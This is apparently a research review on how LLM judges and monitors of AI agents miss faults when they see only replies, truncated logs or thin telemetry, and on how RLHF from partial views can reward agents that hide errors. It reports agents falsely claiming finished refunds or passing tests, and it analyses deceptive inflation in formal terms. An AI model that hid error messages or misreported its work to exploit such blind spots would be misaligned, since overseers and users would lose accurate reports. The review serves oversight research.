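$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\big]$$

Here τᵢ is a faulty run, τᵢ⁰ is the faultless run it came from, and ŷ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 if it flags everything, even though its recall is then perfect. When both runs end in the same reply, a judge that sees only the reply gets the same input for both, so its expected score is 0, as the total variation bound implies.

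The last column of the table is for the same model when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge, recall | Reply-only judge, paired | Step-checking judge, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
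| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Pays an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge's fairly high recall on skipped eligibility checks is misleading, because the judge was simply prone to flagging refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, but none of the 50 faultless runs in which the agent had rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Mohammadi planted the skipped checks only in runs where a refund was due, which were the runs the judge already tended to flag.

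Recall also changed without any relevant change to the test. In October, Mohammadi repeated the August test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four kinds with unchanged replies fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't, so it appears to catch the ones that matter most. But the paired figures, +0.39 and +0.05, come entirely from the two kinds of fault that change the reply.

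Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. It still named the right step in three quarters of the faulty runs it flagged, so its choice of step depended on the record even though its verdict didn't.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faulty runs with unchanged replies. It raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs, but that is too few runs to clear it for real use, because its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

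In October, Mohammadi tested every combination of what the judge saw and what it was told to do, to separate the two effects. When a fault left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the reply scored about 0 with either instruction. A judge that saw every step scored +1.00 when told to check each step, and +0.69 when told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to.

The model therefore needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 lookups of invented products and only 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups. Those lookups didn't affect the refund, so a judge asked about the reply had some reason to ignore them.

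Both versions failed on invented promises. The step-checking judge caught 9 of 50, and eight of those contained the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. It caught only one of the 42 runs that used the other three sentences. In one run it missed, the reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found each correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Its instructions included the rule against unsupported claims, and it could see the evidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

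A larger or newer model might well catch these promises. The zeros for the reply-only judge hold for any model, but the other figures come from one small model on one simulated desk. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When Qwen 2.5 14B handled 60 cases as the agent, 13 runs failed the automatic checks, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these 13 runs, though it caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the case were resolved.

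### Claims of finished work

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports that it has finished, but the state of the system it was working in shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by falsely claiming success. The share was 45% for airline and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check may explain the difference, though telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

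Seeing the whole run didn't help LLM judges much. Advani tested five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, with five kinds of prompt. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Neither removing the agent's closing message nor supplying the full task specification got a judge past that level. The judges rated runs with confident phrases such as "successfully" as more complete, whether or not the agent had done the work.

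A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark and the judges were not. Still, its score shows that the records contained signs of failure that the judges weren't using.

In programming, the false claim is often that the tests passed. For *MASIF*, two people audited 45 runs that an LLM had already searched for errors, and found 21 more. Many of these were in long coding runs, where an agent reported passing tests it had never run, or carried on as if it had changed code that it hadn't. To catch a false claim about tests, a judge has to check the record and notice that the test run is missing. The auditors found such errors hard to catch too. Only 5 of the 21 errors were spotted by both auditors, and none of those 5 was a false claim about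 tests or code. *MASIF* suggests linking each such claim to the step that should support it.

An agent's running commentary can mislead a judge in the same way as its final reply. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with experts who had reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had bought it. More than 30% of the runs that each judge passed had actually failed. These were models from 2024 and early 2025.

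### Checking the result instead

A developer could check the state the agent leaves behind instead of what it writes. At Mohammadi's desk, this would catch all 125 faulty runs that ended in the wrong refund or a missing escalation, but none of the other 175, including the 25 in which the agent paid the right amount without checking eligibility.

Agents also reach correct results in forbidden ways even when nobody has planted a fault. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls these runs corrupt successes. Advani reports that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on a customer-service benchmark contained procedural violations, though LLM judges made some of those assessments.

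But a judge that failed every run with a bad step would be too strict. *MASIF* found at least one local error in 54% of successful runs by teams of agents. Only 51 of the 225 errors in those runs carried into later steps unrepaired, and even those did not make the runs fail.

Automatic checks of results can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own rules recognised only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the name in a full sentence.

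Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWORLD-PRO* that checking the final result gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the start of a task and one that fails near the end. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of an agent's run on each task. Scoring subgoals also exposes wasted work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. The researchers didn't score the same runs by their final result, so the study can't show how often the two methods would give different results.

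### The last few screenshots

When an agent operates a web browser, much of the evidence is in screenshots, and many developers show the judge only the last few. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V as the judge and gave it the task, the agent's answer and the last k screenshots. Its agreement with human raters rose as k increased, and reached 85.3% (a kappa of 0.70) when it saw the whole run. The runs were fairly short, with at most 15 steps each.

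Later developers kept this method. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the last 15 screenshots. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses the last five and takes a majority vote of three GPT-4o verdicts. Voting can't reveal a fault that was visible only on an earlier screen. Mohammadi also tried a vote among three samples of the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost and caught no more faults. Most of the invented promises that the vote missed had been missed by all three samples.

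*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared two such judges with human raters on runs of different lengths. Both agreed with the raters less as runs grew longer, one because it saw only the final screenshot and missed important intermediate steps, and the other, WebVoyager's judge, because it received more screenshots than it could handle.

How a judge sees the final page also matters. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied how they showed it the final page. An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's contents. In the table, precision is the share of runs the judge passed that had actually succeeded.

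| Final page shown as | Precision | Successful runs passed | Runs with repeated loops flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

The judge was almost as precise without the page as with it, so it was probably relying heavily on the agent's own account. It also noticed loops most often without the page. In a loop, an agent repeats actions without getting anywhere. With a screenshot, the judge's loop flags were more often correct (92% compared with 78%), but it missed most of the loops. Lù and colleagues suspect that the extra material distracts the judge.

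### One step at a time, or the whole run

A developer can avoid sending so many screenshots at once by asking the judge about each step separately and combining the answers. (Mohammadi's step-checking judge differed in that it received the whole run.) *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared judging steps separately with judging the screenshots together, using 128 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a simulated iPhone. Four people marked whether each run met a list of criteria, such as sending a particular message, and whether it succeeded overall.

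When the judge was given the whole run, it agreed with people about overall success in 89% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. When it was given one step at a time, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.61. The step-by-step version was too lenient. It wrongly passed 188 of 1,094 criteria, compared with 79 for the whole-run version, but the published accuracy implies that it wrongly failed only about 20, compared with 69.

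Much of this leniency probably comes from the way Jang and colleagues combined the answers. A criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it at any step, so one mistake was enough to pass it. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting an unmet criterion at each step. Over 34 steps, the average length of a run by this agent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be

$$1 - 0.98^{34} \approx 0.50$$

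if the mistakes were independent. A stricter rule for combining answers might do better, but it would have to allow for criteria that the agent really does meet at a single step. The step-by-step judge also can't tell that a later action undid an earlier one.

Even when it saw the whole run, the judge assessed what the agent reported less accurately than what it did. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed with people on 15% of the criteria about reports and answers, where people may also disagree with each other more. Using a larger judge didn't help. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less often than GPT-5.4 Mini did, and it wrongly failed 27 of the 128 runs.

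Wang and colleagues also moved from single steps to whole runs for OSWorld-Pro. Their first design asked separately about every combination of step and subgoal, or roughly 500 questions for an average task before any follow-up. They then tried one request per step, with a reminder of which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. This took fewer requests, but they had to run in order, which was slow. The final design puts the whole run into a single request. The researchers give no accuracy figures for the earlier designs, so the case for the change rests mainly on cost and speed.

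When shown the whole run, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human labels 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. It was much worse at judging whether a particular step had made progress. On macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" labels equally, it scored 74.7 out of 100, while people scored 94.1.

A single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. Claude, Gemini and the open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the input.

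## How does material drop out before the judge reads it?

Most losses between an agent and its judge produce no error. A request that exceeds a model's size limit does return one, so the developer learns that the judge never saw the run. Suppose the agent in the cooking example orders peanuts from the grocer. The record of that order can disappear at six points, even if nobody removes anything on purpose.

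| Point | How content vanishes | What happens to the peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The logging software never writes it down | The log shows an order, but not what was in it |
| Delivery | The program that forwards log entries crashes or runs out of memory | The entry for the order never arrives |
| Conversion to text | The software copies some fields and skips others | The order becomes a blank step |
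| Shortening | A length limit cuts long steps | The shopping list ends before the peanuts |
| Extraction | A model lists the evidence, then judges from its list | The list omits the photo of the label |
| Handover | The judge gets an old or altered file | The judge reads yesterday's order |

### Fifty-three blank steps

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues measured the effects of losing material during conversion to text. The software they examined was meant to test whether an LLM judge flags more errors when it sees what happened after a step. They chose one wrong and one correct tool-calling step from each of 30 recorded runs. The judge saw each step in a short view, which ended before the tool's result, and in a full view, which continued to the end of the run.

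An agent often calls a tool without writing a message. It puts the tool's name and arguments in a separate structured field, which the conversion software skipped, so 53 of the 60 steps were blank. The other seven kept their text but lost their calls. Every file still matched its recorded hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, because a hash only reveals changes made after the software writes the file, and the calls were already missing by then.

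Xia and colleagues asked the judge twice whether the step was a mistake. The judge had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot decide", and they counted the step as flagged only if both answers were "yes". In the short view, Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" both times for all 26 blank wrong steps. Four other judges flagged between 7 and 20 of those 26, but they also flagged between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank correct steps.

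The table shows how many of the 30 wrong and 30 correct steps each judge flagged in the short view, before and after the researchers restored the calls.

| Judge | Wrong steps, calls missing | Wrong steps, calls restored | Correct steps, calls missing | Correct steps, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
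| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

Three of the judges had slightly higher recall when they couldn't see the action, so a researcher who looked only at recall would have noticed nothing wrong. The false-alarm rate was more revealing, but a high rate could also mean that the judge is too strict.

Abstaining was the better response, but it doesn't identify the problem either. A judge might abstain because a step is ambiguous, because the judge needs the tool's result, or because the software lost the action. None of the permitted answers let the judge report a defective input, and the study counted an abstention as not raising a flag.

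That counting rule helped create an apparent effect of later context. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 wrong steps in the short view and 17 in the full view. For correct steps, the numbers were 0 and 2. The study's measure is the increase for wrong steps minus the increase for correct ones:

$$(17-2)-(2-0)=13$$

It looked as if the judge needed hindsight to recognise mistakes. But 14 of the 17 flags in the full view were on steps that had been blank in the short view, where the judge had abstained. The later messages probably let it work out what the missing action had been. With the calls restored, the judge flagged 20 wrong steps without any hindsight, and the contrast almost disappeared:

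$$(22-20)-(2-2)=2$$

With the calls missing, the other judges' contrasts were 0, 5, 4 and −1, so using a different judge would have led to a different conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the published counts imply that restoring the calls raised the contrast from 0 to 5. With 30 runs, differences of that size could easily be noise.

### Four obligations and their tests

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for software that prepares a judge's input. None of the tests needs a live judge, because a small program can take the judge's place and record which files it reads.

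| Obligation | Test | Result in this pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives conversion to text | Convert a message that contains only a tool call, and compare the output with the source | The software dropped the call |
| The checking software covers every requirement | Break each requirement on purpose and see whether a checker objects | Two checkers accepted a tool result that belonged to no call |
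| A failed check stops all later steps | Make a check fail, then start the next step | The stand-in judge read a file from the failed run |
| The judge reads exactly what the checkers approved | Change a file after the last check | The stand-in judge read the changed file |

The two checkers had separate code but followed the same written plan, which required each call to have a result and each result to have a call. Both tested only the first requirement. One checker also hashed the same text twice and compared the hashes, so the comparison could never fail.

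The researchers then constructed 19 faulty cases and added three controls, one at a time. Stopping after any failed step blocked 11 cases. Rechecking the files just before use blocked four more, and requiring a call for every tool result blocked another three. The remaining case was a leftover script that never ran. Blocking 18 cases is a good sign, but the people who designed the cases knew the code and had developed the controls on the same 30 runs. The controls would also have missed a change to line endings made before the software took its final hashes, which was not among the 19 cases.

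### Logs that were never complete

Some material is never logged, so comparing what the judge sees with the log can't reveal that it is missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common standard for recording what software does, makes it optional to record the messages to and from a language model, which often contain personal data. A developer who keeps the defaults may therefore have a record of the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped, but not the messages.

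Recorded entries can also get lost in delivery. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives the example of OPA, a program that approves or rejects requests. OPA holds its decision log in memory before uploading it, and discards the oldest entries when the memory is full.

Cryptographic checks on a log can't reveal an action that nobody logged. In a hash chain, for example, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits, but an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the software running an agent kept a hash chain over its own log. The chain revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. An agent's own signed log therefore can't prove that the agent never broke a rule, although a single authentic entry can prove that it did.

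Several incomplete logs can at least show roughly how much is missing. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log caught 48 of the first log's 80, or 60%. If the logs lose entries independently, the second also caught 60% of all actions, so the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{80\times 60}{48} = 100$$

The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions while killing and restarting the programs that forward log entries, with all the logging software at its default settings. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems. If those count as failures, the success rate is just under the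 90% target.

The method worked only because one of its sources was a record of the final state of the system the agent had changed. With just the two logs, the interval was right in 10 of the 277 runs. The method can also fail without warning when losses aren't independent. In one simulation, the logs lost actions a fifth more often if those actions left no trace in the final state, and the interval was right only 19% of the time. Even with a correct estimate, a judge doesn't know what the missing actions were.

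A log can also list every action and still lack the information needed to answer a particular question. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records each database query but not what the agent asked for or received. They prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never includes, no number of entries can settle whether the agent obeyed it. For example, if a user must approve every payment, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether the agent complied.

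### What a thin record does to the verdict

A judge with an incomplete log can still be very good at detecting that a run failed. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, planted faults in which one step chose the wrong record and a later step changed it. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's generic format, five recent models detected failures almost perfectly, but they named the step that caused the failure in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always blamed the later step, where the damage became visible. With the full log, they named the correct step in 34% to 97% of cases.

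Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different causes but identical views, and told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. In the more detailed of these views, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max always did. Xu's older monitors rarely abstained, so at least some newer models seem better at recognising when they can't know.

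The effect also appears in failures that nobody planted, though it is smaller. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with everything each agent had received and produced. An LLM-based method found the decisive step in 30% of them, but in only 17% when the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also examined Who&When, an older collection of 184 failures that records only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of those cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log.

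That limit affects any score on Who&When. For CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues gave judges 126 Who&When runs, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 picked the decisive step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 45% to 50%. In some of the remaining runs, probably no judge could identify the decisive step from these records, but the scores don't show how many.

CatchBench covers three stages of an agent's work. Before a run, a judge has only the agent's configuration and looks for permissions that the task doesn't need. During a run, it sees the steps so far and predicts whether the agent will fail. Afterwards, it has the finished record and looks for the cause of any failure. The questions and labels differ between stages, so a higher score at a later stage wouldn't show that the extra evidence helped.

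The test during a run allows a fairer comparison, because the same methods are applied to the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the same runs. One statistical method, which used the run's size and the links between its steps, had an AUROC of 0.74 on the first quarter of coding runs and 0.80 on whole runs. But failed coding runs tended to be shorter, so their first quarters were shorter too. A model that used only size reached 0.79 on the first quarter, so much of the early signal may come from total length, which nobody would know during a real run. On customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the whole record.

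### Discarded runs and misleading labels

Some researchers discard runs whose records are too incomplete to judge. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 1,674 failed runs by web-search agents and kept 1,243. Their reasons included a log that was cut off, lacked the agent's reasoning, or was missing decisive evidence because a search returned nothing or a page wouldn't load. Other reasons, such as a flawed question, had nothing to do with the log. The researchers don't report how many runs each reason removed.

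Discarding such runs makes the test fairer to the judge, but the result covers only failures that someone could diagnose. The best system found the exact step in 45% of the remaining runs and would presumably do worse on all 1,674.

If researchers keep incomplete runs, they may mistake a recording problem for bad behaviour. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audits programs that label agents' runs automatically. In its chemistry test, the software serving gpt-oss-20b returned many of the model's tool calls as plain text, which ended those runs. The model's accuracy was 52% when those runs were counted as wrong answers, and 97% on the runs that the software handled correctly.

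They also had eight models solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time. Suppose it returns 29 instead of 30, and the model continues with 30 without comment. The model has corrected the error, but a program that looks for repeated calculations records that the model checked nothing. Individual models silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose outcome the software could determine. Some models don't return their reasoning, so they may have noticed the error in text that never reached the log.

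People found these checks hard to identify too. In 30 of 40 runs, two annotators who had not seen the automatic labels agreed on whether the model had checked its work, for a kappa of only 0.29.

Still, evidence that seems missing from a log may be there in a form the software doesn't recognise. A program that traced wrong numbers through one model's runs could not determine what had happened to 56 of the 155 wrong numbers. Adeniji and colleagues then extended the program to detect numbers inside longer calculations and in the model's prose. On the same logs, the number of undecided cases fell to 6.

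## What does a model learn from judgments made on a partial view?

If logging software accidentally drops an error message, the judge may pass a failed run. If a developer then trains the agent on such verdicts, the agent can learn to suppress error messages itself, even without any intention to deceive, because runs without them score better.

### Rewarding the believed outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this process mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters' preferences supply the reward. A rater sees a partial view of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run they believe turned out better.

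Let s be a full run, G(s) its real value to the rater, and O(s) the rater's view of it. B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater gives to run s′ after seeing view o. A policy π is the agent's way of choosing actions. Its true value J is the average real value of its runs, and its observed value J_obs is the average value that the rater believes they have:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G(s)\big],\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]\Big]$$

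Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest observed value, assuming unlimited comparisons and that a given run always looks the same to the rater. Giving the reward model the whole run doesn't help, because the preferences it learns from still reflect only what the raters saw.

Suppose an agent installs software, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Policy A succeeds 70% of the time and shows its errors, while Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and hides its errors. Both log their successes, but the rater thinks some installations succeed without leaving a message, so when a log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater assumes an 80% chance that the installation succeeded.

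| Policy | Successes | After a failure, the rater sees | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | An error message | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 60% | A silent log | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92 |

Training therefore favours B, the agent that fails more often. The rater doesn't have to be especially trusting, since B is favoured whenever the rater gives a silent log more than a 25% chance of success. The raters of film recommendations were more lenient when they lacked context, which is the kind of error that would help B.

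If the rater knew that B had produced the log and how B behaves, they would count a silent log as a failure, and B's observed value would fall to 0.60. Lang and colleagues prove that the two values always match when the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly. In practice, the agent's behavior changes during training, and a reward model trained on early comparisons still reflects what raters believed then.

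### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater overestimates a run if its believed value is higher than its real value, and underestimates it if the believed value is lower. Lang and colleagues use the average sizes of these errors to define two faults, each relative to some other policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a larger average overestimate and a higher observed value. It makes things look better than they are.
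- Overjustification means that the policy has a smaller average underestimate but a lower true value. It pays a real cost to look good.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best only by observed value with one that is best only by true value. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimate E⁺ minus the average underestimate E⁻ equals the gap between observed and true value:

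$$\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The first policy has a higher observed value and a lower true value than the second, so its gap is larger. A larger gap requires a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. In the example, the gap grows from 0 for A to 0.32 for B, and all of the growth is overestimate.

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which could be trivial. It also doesn't apply if the policy that looks best really is best. That can happen even when raters misjudge individual runs, as long as their errors don't change which policy ranks highest.

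Overjustification is the less obvious fault, because giving a rater more information is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

Suppose a quiet policy completes an installation 70% of the time and logs only its failures. A verbose policy succeeds equally often, but the user dislikes its long log, so each success is worth 0.9 instead of 1. The quiet policy's true value is 0.70 and the verbose one's is 0.63. If the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the agent succeeded or never tried, the quiet policy's observed value is 0.35, and training favours the verbose one.

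More trust doesn't fix this, because an agent that skips the job also leaves a silent log. If the rater thinks a silent log means a 90% chance of success, skipping has an observed value of 0.90 and the quiet installation has one of 0.63. Skipping beats the quiet installation at every level of trust because it never risks a visible failure. In a similar example by Lang and colleagues, about installing a Python package, training also selects either verbose logging or skipping, depending on how trusting the rater is.

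More suspicion can also backfire. In another of their examples, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then attempt a second installation. If the second one will probably fail, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a very suspicious rater takes the lack of further output as a sign of a hidden failure, so training favours attempting the second installation and letting the rater see it probably fail.

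### Can a developer correct for the view?

A developer who knows what raters saw and how they interpreted it can try to work backward from their preferences to the real values. In the example with policies A and B, the rater values a silent log at 0.8. Suppose the developer knows that the rater gives silence an 80% chance of success, and assumes that a silent success is worth 1, the same as a logged one. The value h of a hidden failure follows:

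$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times h=0.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=0$$

With that value, policy B is worth 0.60 and policy A scores higher. Without the assumption about silent successes, the equation has two unknowns. A silent success worth 0 and a hidden failure worth 4 would fit the rater's preferences equally well, and an agent trained on those values would hide failures whenever it could. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the two cases look the same to the rater.

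Lang and colleagues describe exactly when such ambiguity remains. Let **B** be the matrix of the rater's beliefs, and Γ the map from rewards for single states to totals for whole runs. The ambiguity is

$$\ker \mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

The first set contains every change to the runs' values that averages to zero in each view, so the rater's choices would not reveal it. The second contains every change that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the two sets share only the zero change, the preferences determine every run's value up to a constant, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Ambiguity can disappear because runs share states, so a preference about a run the rater sees clearly also provides information about a run the rater doesn't see clearly.

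They tested this correction on a simulated rater in four small cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, so they attribute that success to luck.

The correction also depends on knowing the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. But a small error can still reverse a ranking. If the developer in the example assumed the rater saw a 70% chance that silence meant success, instead of 80%, the calculated value of a hidden failure would be 0.33. Policy B would then appear to be worth 0.73 and beat A again.

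In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model raters' beliefs about features of an agent's behavior, because nobody forms explicit probabilities over every possible run of a complex agent. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these raters believed they were seeing a grasp, the developer can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward real grasps.

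This approach also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it, such as one who can't tell whether a proof is correct. Lang and Forré show that the developer's model of the rater's beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent whatever the true model could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

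### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

An assistant may hide information without exploiting its rater. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant whose reward depends on the real outcome for the human, although only the human knows exactly which outcomes are good.

In one example, logging is off and an installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. RLHF can instead reward leaving logging off, because the agent's reward depends on how the run looks and not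 on what the human could do with accurate information.

Emmons and colleagues identify three situations in which withholding information does help the human:

- The assistant knows something it can't communicate directly. If it knows which software versions are compatible, it can remove the others from a list. When it can simply tell the human, this reason disappears.
- The assistant needs to learn what the human prefers. It can make two similar computers look different and see which one the human picks. This reason disappears if the human can tell the assistant directly.
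- The human makes more mistakes with more information. In their example, a short summary states which of two command options is better, and a full manual also gives the size of the difference.

The third case assumes that the human chooses the better option more reliably when the difference looks larger. The better option is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. With the summary, the human expects a difference of 4 every time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the human makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1 and gets 3.86 on average. The benefit is small and depends on this model of human error, but it shows that an assistant can hide details for the user's sake. A monitor that treated every omission as deception would flag this assistant too.

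### When raters knew more than the reward model

The reverse problem occurs when raters have information that the reward model doesn't receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training then ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. Suppose ten users ask for a quick noodle sauce, and the reward model receives only that request.

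| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six without an allergy | Peanut | Tomato | Butter |
| Four with a nut allergy | Tomato | Butter | Peanut |

Peanut wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other sauces, for a Borda count of 0.60. Tomato wins 40% against peanut and 100% against butter, for a count of 0.70. Butter scores 0.20. The reward model therefore ranks tomato first, even though six of the ten users prefer peanut.

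That happens to be the safe result, but the danger of an allergic reaction did not affect it. If three users had an allergy instead of four, peanut would score 0.70 and tomato 0.65. The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. Without the butter sauce, peanut would beat tomato by six votes to four.

Raters can also exploit this rule. If the six peanut lovers falsely put tomato last, its score falls to 0.40 and peanut wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

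Another rule is to rank responses by their average benefit, which would count a hospital visit as much worse than a slightly dull dinner. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training gives this ranking if the hidden information adds the same kind of random variation to every response. An allergy doesn't, because it affects the peanut sauce far more than the other responses. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't show how strongly the rater felt.

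Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a data set in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without giving the model the criterion each rater used. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around an assistant's safety training. One version of the new model, which used the low end of the range as each response's score, preferred the harmful response for 13%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful responses was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

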